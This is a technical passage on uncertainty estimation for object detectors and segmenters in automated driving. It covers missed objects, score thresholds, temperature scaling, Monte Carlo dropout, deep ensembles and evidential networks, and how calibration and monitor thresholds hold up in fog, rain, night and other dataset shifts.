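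Repeated runs find some objects that a single run misses. On rendered indoor scenes, the share of known objects found rose from 16.5% with one ordinary run to 27.8% with 42 dropout runs, each at the setting with the best balance of misses and false boxes. But the method gives no uncertainty estimate for the other 72%. The number of boxes that gave an unknown object a known label also rose, from 18,331 to 32,034.

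Missed objects carry no confidence score partly because of the order of the processing steps. According to *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020), some detectors apply dropout at every anchor position, so they estimate uncertainty even for boxes that they later discard. Most methods then filter the boxes in the usual way, which discards those estimates too. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) uses a different method with the same limit. It estimates an error probability for each reported box and has to count misses separately.

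Ensembles help only if their members miss different objects. *How To Effectively Train An Ensemble Of Faster R-CNN Object Detectors* (2023) describes an ensemble that saves computation by sharing one region proposal network among several classifiers. If that network proposes no box for an object, every member misses it and there is no disagreement among them.

Fully separate detectors also share errors. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured this in a driving simulator, counting missed objects and false boxes together. A single small YOLO detector got 19% of cases wrong. When they added a second YOLO of another generation, both were wrong in about 15% of cases. When the second detector was instead FCOS, which has a different architecture, both were wrong in 8%. With five different detectors, all five were wrong in 4%. No voting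 rule can correct an error that all members make. Deep ensembles usually consist of copies of one architecture, so their errors probably overlap at least as much as those of the two YOLOs. Using different input data doesn't guarantee independent errors either, as *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found with networks that were given views of three-dimensional digits from different directions.

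To benefit from ensemble members that differ, the system must accept a box that only one of them reports, but it then also accepts every member's false boxes.

### Detectors without anchor boxes

Detection transformers, or DETRs, produce a fixed number of predictions, typically several hundred, from learned inputs called queries. They use no anchor grid and no separate step for removing duplicates. Each prediction consists of a box and a set of class probabilities, including one for "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each labelled object with exactly one query, and the loss trains all other queries to predict "no object".

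Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, worked out what this rewards. Suppose a query has a probability $P$ of being the one paired with a certain object, and the loss multiplies the "no object" terms by a weight $w$, often 0.1. The loss is smallest if the query gives the presence of an object a probability of

$$p^*=\frac{P}{P+w(1-P)} .$$

For $P=0.99$ this is 0.999, and for $P=0.01$ it is 0.09. One query per object therefore learns a calibrated score, and the others learn scores near zero. The proof covers images with a single object, but tests on COCO showed the same pattern. The suppressed queries often still place their boxes accurately, because each has some chance of being paired with the object during training, and a bad box would then increase the loss.

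A low score may therefore reflect real doubt, for example about a person pictured on a billboard, or it may belong to a spare box on an obvious pedestrian. Park and colleagues also show that calibration error ignores missed objects, so choosing the threshold to minimise it leads to a value near 1, at which the detector discards almost everything. Their alternative averages the error over real objects instead of reported boxes and gives each object without a box the maximum penalty. For most of the transformers they tested, the threshold chosen this way is about 0.3.

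Recent measurements don't suggest that detection transformers have solved the problem of missed objects. In *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026), a small version of RT-DETR, a fast detection transformer, missed 30.5% of COCO objects at a threshold of 0.3. That lies between the figures for Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, though the comparison is rough because a score of 0.3 need not mean the same in different detectors. *MicroVision* (2026) tests detectors on pedestrians, cyclists and e-scooters. The transformer RF-DETR had the best average precision, at 0.726 against 0.687 for YOLO11 and 0.580 for Faster R-CNN, but YOLO11 was better at small pedestrians and cyclists, which are often distant.

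### What a lower threshold costs

Most missed objects had a low score somewhere in the network, so an engineer can recover many of them by lowering the threshold. The counts for RT-DETR on 5,000 COCO images show the drawback of doing this.

| Score threshold | Missed objects | False boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 22,606 (61%) | 1,128 |
| 0.5 | 17,184 (47%) | 4,930 |
| 0.3 | 11,206 (30%) | 26,296 |

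Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 adds 0.7 false boxes for each recovered object. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 adds 3.6 per recovered object, and the detector then reports about five false boxes per image. Some of these will be harmless. Feifel and colleagues argue that a second box on a real pedestrian disturbs an automated car less than a "ghost detection" where nobody is standing.

Detectors miss some objects at every confidence threshold. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) lists the miss rate of the pedestrian detector ALFNet as 61% at a threshold of 0.75, 44% at 0.5, 34% at 0.25 and still 7% at zero.

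The same threshold can also affect detectors very differently. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) tested detectors that search for whatever a text prompt names, using forest images that contained no people or their belongings. At a threshold of 0.25, GLIP reported about 21 false boxes per image, while OWLv2 reported none.

Fewer misses at a fixed threshold can therefore mean only that the scores went up. The RT-DETR counts come from a test of an added module. At a threshold of 0.3, the module cut misses by 24% but more than doubled the false boxes. With each version at its own best threshold, it cut misses by under 2%, so its main effect was to raise the scores.

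### Missed obstacles in segmentation

If a segmenter misses a crate on the road, it labels the crate's pixels "road", and their confidence scores refer to that label. If the crate's pixels and the empty asphalt beside them both score 0.98 for "road", a monitor can't use the score to tell them apart. This can be worse than a detector outputting no box for the crate, because the segmenter marks the occupied space as drivable.

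Even a clear drop in confidence is easy to overlook. A crate of 40 by 20 pixels fills about 0.04% of an image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels. If confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.50 across the whole crate, the average over the image would fall by only 0.0002. A monitor can look for local drops instead, but Kendall and Gal found high uncertainty along object edges in general, so the crate's uncertain outline may look much like a kerb's. The missed obstacle still has scores in this case, and obstacle benchmarks can test how often they fall.

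### Signals inside the network

In the 2022 analysis by Miller and colleagues, whenever Faster R-CNN's classifier mistook an object for background, the region proposal network had already marked it as a possible object. A region with high objectness but no reported box might therefore indicate a missed object.

This is less encouraging than it sounds because it follows from the definitions. Miller and colleagues attribute a miss to the classifier only if a well-placed box reached it, and in Faster R-CNN every such box comes from the proposal network. They did not test the warning. COCO images contain about seven labelled objects on average, so most of the 1,000 proposals per image must be duplicates or background, and a monitor that raised an alarm for every unused proposal would do so constantly. The idea works only if missed objects have sufficiently higher objectness than empty regions,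 and the analysis does not report that difference. The warning also can't help with the 20% of COCO misses for which no proposal covered the object.

Park and colleagues tested a signal from discarded boxes. They took the average confidence of the boxes that a detection transformer keeps and subtracted a multiple of the average for those it drops. When the network doesn't clearly assign an object to one query, the spare queries keep slightly higher scores, so the difference shrinks. Across four detectors on COCO, this difference had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.66 with the detector's accuracy on each image, compared with 0.46 to 0.54 for the confidence of boxes kept at a threshold of 0.3. On foggy street scenes, the correlations were only 0.28 to 0.35 for the difference and 0.20 to 0.26 for the kept boxes. The discarded boxes thus contain useful information, but the difference is a single score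 for the whole image and doesn't show where an object is missing. Other monitors, such as those of Yatbaz and colleagues and Zimmermann and colleagues, learn to predict misses from the detector's internal activations.

How much trace of a missed object remains in the network depends on why it was missed. *SparseVoxelDet* (2026) sorted 15,215 misses from a detector that finds drones with an event camera, which records only changes in brightness. In 68% of them, the network had a well-placed box, but its score was below the threshold of 0.25. In 302 cases (2%), the network had no box overlapping the drone, and in all of these the camera had recorded no events inside the box outlining the drone.

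## How temperature scaling, dropout and ensembles estimate uncertainty

Engineers mostly estimate uncertainty with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout or deep ensembles. Temperature scaling adjusts a trained network's confidence, while the other two compare several outputs for the same image. All three can miss a confident error, for different reasons. If the detector misses an object completely, they have no output to assess.

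### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling needs a trained network and some labelled images that the network did not train on. Guo and colleagues leave the network's weights alone and divide all its raw scores by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$\hat q=\max_k\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. $T$ is set to the value that minimises the cross-entropy loss on held-out images, which takes a fraction of a second to find.

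Suppose the raw scores for "road", "pavement" and "car" are 8, 2 and 0. At $T=1$ the confidence in "road" is 0.997. At $T=2$ the scores become 4, 1 and 0, and the confidence is 0.936. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number never changes which is largest, so the label is still "road", even if that is wrong.

Temperature scaling corrects average confidence well. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, it reduced the expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. Guo and colleagues also tried a separate factor for each class, and the fitted factors were almost equal. A full matrix of factors overfitted the held-out images and left an error of 25.5%, which was worse than no correction.

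But temperature scaling applies the same $T$ to every input, so it can't separate familiar inputs from strange ones. If the pixels of a mattress on the road also get the scores 8, 2 and 0, the network's confidence in them drops from 0.997 to 0.936, just as it does for real asphalt. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out images and the images the network sees later come from the same distribution, so $T$ only reflects how overconfident the network is on familiar data.

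For a detector that passes each class score through a sigmoid, as YOLO does, dividing the scores by $T$ preserves their order, so it only moves the monitor's threshold. With a softmax over three or more classes, the order of confidences across images can change. For example, with 20 classes, an image where one rival scores 2 below the top class and the rest are far behind has a confidence of 0.881. An image where all 19 rivals score 5 below the top class has a confidence of 0.887. At $T=2$, these become 0.73 and 0.39. The new order may be better or worse for picking out errors, but $T$ is not fitted to improve this.

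### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a training technique that disables a random share of a network's units at every step, so that the network can't rely too much on any one of them. Engineers normally switch it off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on. They run the same input through the network $R$ times, with different units disabled each time, and estimate the mean and variance from the outputs $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_R$:

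$$\bar y=\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\hat y_r,\qquad \mathrm{Var}\approx\frac1\tau+\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\hat y_r^{\,2}-\bar y^{\,2}.$$

The term $1/\tau$ is a fixed allowance for noise in the data, and the rest is the variance of the runs. If five runs put a parked car at 41, 44, 38, 43 and 39 metres, the mean is 41 metres and the variance of the runs is 5.2. With a noise allowance of 1, the total variance is 6.2, a standard deviation of about 2.5 metres. A classifier averages its class probabilities over the runs instead. Any network trained with dropout can do this without retraining, but $R$ runs need $R$ times the computation.

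Gal and Ghahramani justify the procedure with Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of all possible sets of weights, giving more weight to those that the training data make more plausible (the posterior distribution). The plausible sets make similar predictions where the data determine the answer, but their predictions can differ elsewhere. Calculating this average exactly is infeasible for a large network, so Gal and Ghahramani replace the posterior with a simpler distribution in which whole columns of the weight matrices are randomly zero. Each dropout run uses weights drawn from that distribution. They show that ordinary dropout training, with a penalty on large weights, brings the simpler distribution as close as possible to the posterior of a related statistical model, the deep Gaussian process.

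They also trained networks on carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and had them predict values far outside the training period. The predictions were nonsensical with or without repeated runs, but the spread of the runs at least showed that the predictions were uncertain.

### Whether the spread reflects the data

A measure of what the network has yet to learn should shrink as data accumulate, but Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proved in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the spread of dropout predictions need not. If the dropout rate and the penalty on the weights are fixed, including every training example twice leaves the average loss unchanged, so the best weights and the spread also stay the same.

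They call this result "somewhat contrived" and add a worked example. A linear network with $d$ units, each kept with probability $p$, estimates the average of some quantity. The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its predictions satisfy

$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{dp}} .$$

With 100 units and half of them dropped, the standard deviation is 10% of the estimate, or 4 metres for a distance of 40 metres. Dropping only a tenth of the units reduces it to 1.3 metres. The formula does not include the number of measurements or how much they vary, so taking more measurements does not change the standard deviation.

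A monitor can still work if the spread is wrong by a constant factor, because it only needs the ranking. In this example the ranking is also useless, because the spread is proportional to the estimate. In large networks, the spread does vary with the input in ways that the linear case can't show. Osband and colleagues found that the spread also failed to shrink with more data in a small non-linear network.

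Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) had already addressed the problem of the fixed dropout rate in *Concrete Dropout*. They point out that a network with a fixed rate can reduce the spread of its predictions only by shrinking its weights, but it needs those weights to fit the data. They therefore let training adjust the rate, using a term that favours 0.5 but loses influence as the amount of data grows. On noisy points along a straight line, the learned rates fell from about 0.5 with 10 points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the spread shrank too. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation, but note that nothing guarantees how quickly it improves or how close it gets to the exact answer.

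In some simple cases, a network with one hidden layer provably can't estimate higher uncertainty in the gap between two well-covered groups of training data than inside them, whatever its dropout rate, so learning the rate can't fix this. If deep networks behaved the same way, one trained on clear days and on heavy snow might estimate no extra uncertainty in sleet. The dropout runs also all come from one trained network. If it has learned to treat pavement as evidence for a pedestrian, many of its units probably encode that association, and disabling some at random will leave most of it in place.

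### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks that engineers train separately. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommend five networks with the same architecture. Each one starts from different random weights and sees the training examples in a different random order. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' probabilities:

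$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(y\mid x).$$

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried to make the members more different by training each one on its own random resample of the data, but this made the results worse. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually do better with more data. Each member of a deep ensemble therefore normally trains on the full training set.

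To measure uncertainty, researchers use the entropy $H[p]=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes are equally likely. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes the usual way to split it:

$$H[\bar p]=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H[p_m]+I .$$

The average entropy of the members represents aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder $I$ measures their disagreement and represents epistemic uncertainty. It equals the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which is how much we would learn about one from knowing the other, and is zero if all the members give the same probabilities. The same formula works for Monte Carlo dropout, with runs in place of members. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) had earlier shown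 how to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks, and used this to choose which data to collect next.

Suppose five ensemble members each classify a crate on the road as either "road" or "obstacle". The table shows three possible outcomes. Entropy is calculated with natural logarithms, so its maximum is 0.693.

| Probability of "road" from each member | Average entropy | Disagreement | Total |
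|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.96, 0.98 | 0.111 | 0.002 | 0.113 |
| 0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.104 | 0.570 | 0.674 |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.673 | 0 | 0.673 |

Ensembles are most useful in the second row, where each member is confident but two contradict the other three. A single network would not have revealed this uncertainty. In the third row, the members agree that the image is ambiguous, which a single network would also have shown. In the first row, all five members make the same mistake. Their average confidence in "road" is 0.976 and their disagreement is almost zero, as they would be for empty asphalt, so the monitor accepts the output.

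### Why ensemble members share errors

Different starting weights and a different order of examples don't correct mistakes in the training data. If the labels for windows record the distance to the wall behind the glass, all five members learn that wrong distance. If pavement predicts pedestrians in the data, all five can rely on it to detect pedestrians. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) suggests that image classifiers may make such similar errors because any sufficiently flexible network will find the same shortcuts. A shared architecture also makes the members' errors more alike. If the first layers shrink the image so much that a small obstacle disappears, every member misses it.

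*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measured the overlap by training pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and correlating their errors across images. The correlation would be 0 if the errors were independent. It was 0.71 for pairs trained on the same data, whether or not they shared an architecture or a method for setting the starting weights. Training the two networks on separate halves of the data lowered it to 0.58.

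However, networks trained on separate halves were also less accurate, so the lower correlation did not reduce the number of letters that both networks got wrong. The reported accuracies imply that both were wrong on about 6.5% of the letters in either case, compared with about 1% if their errors had been independent.

Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the images into eight equal groups by how unsure the two networks were. With shared data, the correlation was about 0.45 in the least confident group and 1.0 in the most confident ones. If that holds more widely, two networks make the same errors when they are most confident, so their disagreement won't reveal the errors that are most important for a monitor to catch. The most confident groups probably contain few errors, though, so these figures may rest on only a few images.

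Training can make the errors of ensemble members less correlated, but pushing this too far can make the members much less accurate. Gottschalk and colleagues penalised pairs of networks for repeating each other's errors. A mild penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. A very strong penalty lowered the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

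Tests on larger networks also find shared errors. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compared sixteen standard image classifiers with human observers and found that the classifiers' errors coincided more often than those of different people. The errors overlapped most within a family of networks, but the overlap was also high across families. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* reports that retraining one architecture on a very different version of the images reduced the overlap more than switching to another architecture. Changing only the labels may not be enough, since the classifiers in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) still made similar judgments after training with different sets of labels or different backbones.

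Architecture made more difference in Nagao and Machida's driving-simulator tests, where five detectors with different designs were all wrong in only 4% of cases. When they ran a single YOLO detector on images from five cameras mounted 30 centimetres apart, all five outputs were wrong in 10% of cases. But using different designs may also make it less common for every detector to be correct. The five designs were all correct in only 63% of cases, and accepting only unanimous detections reduced average precision to 0.41, from 0.52 for YOLO alone.

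### What the disagreement measures

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why a retrained network might give a different answer: chance in the training process and chance in which examples were collected. Chance in training mattered more in the paper's tests, and ensemble disagreement tracked it closely, with a correlation of about 0.95. Ensembles therefore capture much of the variation due to chance, but neither source of variation includes mistakes that every retrained network would repeat.

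Disagreement also involves no comparison with the training data, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out in a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations. The members can therefore agree on an unfamiliar input. Osband and colleagues give a small example with eleven training points, ten of which have the value zero. Members that differed only in their starting weights fitted all the points and agreed almost everywhere else, including far outside the data. Resampling the data increased disagreement on the side of the non-zero point but not on the other, because resampling zeros gives only zeros.

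Osband and colleagues add a fixed, untrained random network to each ensemble member. Training fits the sum of each member's trained and random networks to the data, so the members agree there, but they can disagree elsewhere because their random networks differ. For linear models with Gaussian noise, a version that also adds noise to the training values gives the exact Bayesian answer. They tested the method on agents that learn by trial and error, which need to know what they have yet to explore, and not on perception.

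Networks in an ensemble can also agree too much in practice. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined ensembles of graph neural networks, which work on linked data such as readings from connected points. The members had different weights but computed nearly the same function, even on shifted data where their errors grew. The paper calls this "epistemic collapse".

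*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows that averaging alone can produce the same effect. Suppose the predictions of single networks vary around their common average with a standard deviation of 4 metres. The averages of independent groups of 16 networks would have a standard deviation of only 1 metre, but the common average may be just as wrong as before. If a very large network behaves like an average of many smaller ones, separately trained copies of it would agree for the same reason.

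Even when ensemble members disagree, their disagreement may add little information beyond one member's confidence. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared familiar and shifted images on which individual members were equally uncertain on average, and found almost identical disagreement. Ensembles disagreed more on shifted data overall, but only because their members were individually less sure there. Confident members may still contradict each other on single images, as in the second row of the table, but the result is evidence against expecting disagreement to rise on strange inputs where each member remains confident.

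### Evidential and other single-pass methods

Five networks need about five times the computation of one, which may be more than a vehicle can supply. BatchEnsemble needs fewer resources because all members share one large weight matrix per layer, and each member rescales the matrix's rows and columns. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four members need about 1.01 million weights instead of 4 million, and all four can run in a single pass.

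*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) found that BatchEnsemble loses most of an ensemble's diversity in making it more efficient. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, disagreement among its predictions was 0.002, against 0.022 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.037 for a deep ensemble. Its calibration error was 0.032, close to a single network's 0.034, while the deep ensemble's was 0.007. The networks in this study were smaller and trained for less time than those in the original BatchEnsemble tests, which may explain why the original results were better.

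Evidential networks are designed to learn epistemic uncertainty directly. For each class they output a positive number $\alpha_k$, and the class probability is $\alpha_k$ divided by the total. The total represents the amount of evidence behind the prediction. Outputs of (9, 1) and (90, 10) both give the first class a probability of 0.9, but the second output represents ten times as much evidence. The numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities.

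Training labels contain the right class but not the right amount of evidence. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) proved that the usual losses do not reward a network for representing its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Suppose that 90% of a group of similar-looking images have the label "pedestrian" and 10% have the label "cyclist". One common loss averages $-\log p_y$ over the Dirichlet distribution that the network outputs. The loss is 0.383 for the output (9, 1) and 0.330 for (90, 10), and it keeps falling towards 0.325 as the predicted evidence grows in the same ratio. The loss therefore favours unlimited evidence, whether the network was trained on ten such images or ten million.

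Developers usually add a penalty on evidence to prevent this, but the amount of evidence then depends on the penalty's strength. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found that the resulting epistemic uncertainty does not vanish even with unlimited data. They argue that evidential networks are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. A monitor can still use them that way, but like other such detectors, they miss errors on familiar scenes.

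## How the methods perform when conditions change

Engineers fit calibration temperatures and choose monitor thresholds on data they have already collected, but the vehicle may later encounter fog, darkness or an unfamiliar city. A 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues made such changes a standard test of uncertainty methods. Later studies have repeated the test with larger networks, pretrained networks and real bad weather.

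### Artificially damaged images

Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on images altered by 16 types of corruption, such as blur, each at five levels of severity. They compared a plain network's confidence with the estimates from temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of ten networks and several approximate Bayesian methods.

Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the damage grew. Temperature scaling did well on undamaged and slightly damaged images, but its calibration error rose sharply with heavier damage. Ensembles stayed the most accurate and degraded least. The table gives the median expected calibration error across the damaged versions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

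| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling falls behind because it keeps applying the correction that suited the undamaged images. Suppose it lowers a network's average confidence to 90%, matching its accuracy. If blur then cuts accuracy to 60% but average confidence only to 80%, the network is overconfident by 20 percentage points because the temperature does not change.

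The ensemble's predictions also got much worse. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, so 0 is perfect. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble scored 0.165 at the lower quartile of the damaged versions and 0.572 at the upper quartile, compared with 0.243 and 0.747 for the plain network. Larger ensembles of up to 50 networks did better, but five networks gave most of the benefit.

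The ranking of methods was less clear on other kinds of data. When the task was predicting clicks on online advertisements and some of the input categories were scrambled, neither temperature scaling nor the ensemble improved on the plain network. Their median calibration errors were 0.113 and 0.100, compared with 0.097 for the plain network. Another test used bacterial DNA and included bacteria from outside the training classes. Even with the ensemble, the best method there, more than 35% of the outputs with a confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted them.

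### Whether one larger network can do the same

An ensemble has more weights than a single network, so its advantage might come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of filters in a single network and found no gain in accuracy or calibration under medium or strong damage.

Abe and colleagues came to a different conclusion by comparing ensembles with single networks that performed equally well on familiar images. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and one much wider network had nearly equal Brier scores, about 0.084 on the CIFAR-10 test set and 0.210 on a newly collected version of it. Both also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one.

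They then examined 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet. A network's accuracy on familiar images closely predicted its accuracy on shifted ones, and ensembles, including those that mixed architectures, followed the same trend as single networks. Ensembles therefore do better under shift mainly because they are better in general, not because combining several networks gives special protection. This fits with their other finding that members' predictions differ no more on shifted images than on familiar ones where each member is equally uncertain.

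The two studies don't really contradict each other. Adding filters doesn't guarantee a better network, and Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training one network to match an ensemble isn't always easy. Ensembling is still a dependable way to improve a network if the vehicle has enough computing power.

Abe and colleagues found that a single network's calibration error on familiar images was barely related to its calibration error on shifted ones. An engineer who picks the network that is best calibrated on clear days therefore has little reason to expect it to be the best calibrated in fog.

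### Real shifts and pretrained networks

Artificial blur and noise may not represent the changes a system encounters in use. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used eight classification tasks with real changes, such as X-rays from other scanners and wildlife photographs from new locations. They trained 420 networks, some from random weights and others from large pretrained networks such as DINOv2 and CLIP.

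The pretrained networks were clearly better calibrated on both familiar and shifted images, with every correction method. A further test showed that this came from the pretraining and not from the networks' larger size. Consistent with the 2019 finding, ensembles of three networks still improved calibration, whether or not the members were pretrained, and combining ensembles with pretraining gave the best results overall.

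Correcting confidence on familiar images alone was still not enough. For single networks, temperature scaling worked better under shift when the images used to fit the temperature included about one texture photograph, unrelated to the task, for every ten ordinary images. This probably works because the network is too confident about the textures, which pushes the temperature up and lowers its confidence in everything. That would also explain why calibration on familiar images often got worse. For ensembles, adding textures often made calibration worse under shift too. Fitting a temperature for each member on ordinary images before averaging worked better.

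*Query2Uncertainty* proposes a more selective correction for 3D box detectors. It estimates how common an object's features were among correct detections in training, and adjusts the temperature for each object accordingly. In tests with a camera detector and a LiDAR detector, this gave better calibration than fixed corrections, both on familiar data and under shift. Roschewitz and colleagues tested a related idea on their classifiers. They found a large gain on one medical dataset, losses with some corrections on another, and little effect on many of the rest.

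### Moving a threshold to new conditions

None of those eight tasks involves driving, and calibration error doesn't show whether a monitor's threshold still works after a change. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested this with LiDAR-based car detectors. They trained one ensemble of four networks on KITTI and another on nuScenes, both collections of recorded drives. A detection counted only if at least three of the four networks placed a box in roughly the same position.

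They used two uncertainty scores. One rises as the members' boxes overlap less, and the other is one minus the members' average confidence. For each score, they chose a threshold that kept the share of accepted detections that were wrong, averaged over frames, below a set limit. They then transferred each threshold between near and far objects, between clear weather and rain, and between the two datasets, which had separate detectors.

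The table shows four moves after which the accepted detections exceeded a limit of 10%, each for one of the two scores.

| Move | AUROC | Wrong share of all detections |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

At long range, errors were more common and the score was worse at identifying them. In rain, the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, but the share of accepted detections that were wrong also rose, from 0.09 to 0.17.

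AUROC did not reveal the problem because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of correct detections and 22% of wrong ones in any weather. In clear weather, 670 of 1,000 detections are correct and 330 are wrong, so the threshold accepts 536 correct and 73 wrong ones, and 12% of accepted detections are wrong. In rain, 580 are correct and 420 are wrong, so it accepts 464 correct and 92 wrong ones, and 17% of accepted detections are wrong. This share rises because more of the detections are wrong in rain, even though the score ranks them as well as before.

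Patel and Jung measured the same rise, from 12% to 17%, when they pooled all accepted detections. The average over frames rose more because it started lower, at 9%. Patel and Jung attribute the difference to a change in how the wrong detections were spread over the frames. A wrong box counts for more in a frame with few accepted boxes.

The threshold chosen on nuScenes failed on KITTI for another reason. The KITTI networks generally agreed more closely with each other, so the median uncertainty of correct detections was 0.12, compared with 0.23 on nuScenes. The threshold was therefore too lenient for KITTI, where it accepted about 25% of wrong detections, compared with 8% on nuScenes, even though the uncertainty score separated right from wrong detections much better on KITTI. The detectors differed as well as the data, so this result shows what can happen when an engineer reuses a threshold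 after retraining, more than what happens when a car enters a new city.

The 10% limit was exploratory, and Patel and Jung's target limits were 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Moving a threshold into rain never clearly broke the 1% limit. But the thresholds that met it after a move kept at most 29% of the correct detections, a false-alarm rate of at least 71%, and one met it by accepting almost no detections. Thresholds used in the conditions they were chosen for kept a median of at most 33%, so the moves were not the main cause. The scores were not good enough to meet the 1% limit without discarding most of the real cars.

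These outcomes were calculated as if every frame were separate evidence, although consecutive frames show the same cars from almost the same place. On that basis, 168 of the 240 outcomes were clear enough to decide whether a threshold met its limit. Patel and Jung say the data must be counted by recorded sequence instead, which leaves only 5 clear outcomes. The threshold met the 10% limit in all five, so none of the failures is statistically established. The rain data came from only 24 scenes, which also differed from the clear-weather scenes in location and traffic, so any difference in results may not be due to rain itself.

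Settling the matter would take much more data than the 150 recordings in the nuScenes validation set. If the true share of wrong detections were just above 1%, and each recording contained either only errors or none, the probability that $n$ independent recordings were all free of errors would be about $0.99^n$. This falls below 5% only at 299 recordings. Choosing a threshold for the 1% limit therefore takes at least 299 recordings for each condition, even if none of them contains an accepted error, and testing it takes another 368.

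The study's limits also apply only to wrong boxes, not missed objects. The merged detections covered 86% of the labelled cars on KITTI but only 40% on nuScenes, where the networks had completed about half of their planned training. If the monitor then rejects a correct box, the motion planner doesn't receive that car either. Patel and Jung therefore say that a safety argument based on such a threshold needs a second limit, for missed objects.

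### Camera detectors in bad weather and at night

Tests of camera detectors show how much misses can matter. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime street scenes, then tested them on another dataset, recorded in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. Average precision, which summarises how well a detector finds objects without adding false boxes, fell by at most 3% in fog, 16% to 24% in snow, 19% to 35% in rain and at least half at night.

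| Detector | Loss of average precision at night | Calibration error, clear day | Calibration error, night |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 58% | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| YOLOv8m | 53% | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| YOLO11m | 54% | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 0.202 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 63% | 0.438 | 0.579 |

Calibration gets worse under shift for Faster R-CNN and DETR, which matches the pattern Ovadia and colleagues found. The YOLO detectors' calibration error instead fell slightly at night, which Mahin and colleagues interpret as a sign of more reliable confidence.

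That is true only of the boxes that the detectors reported. When YOLO11m reported a person, it was right 75% of the time on clear days and 74% at night. But it missed 45% of the people on clear days and 64% at night, and the calibration error doesn't include these misses.

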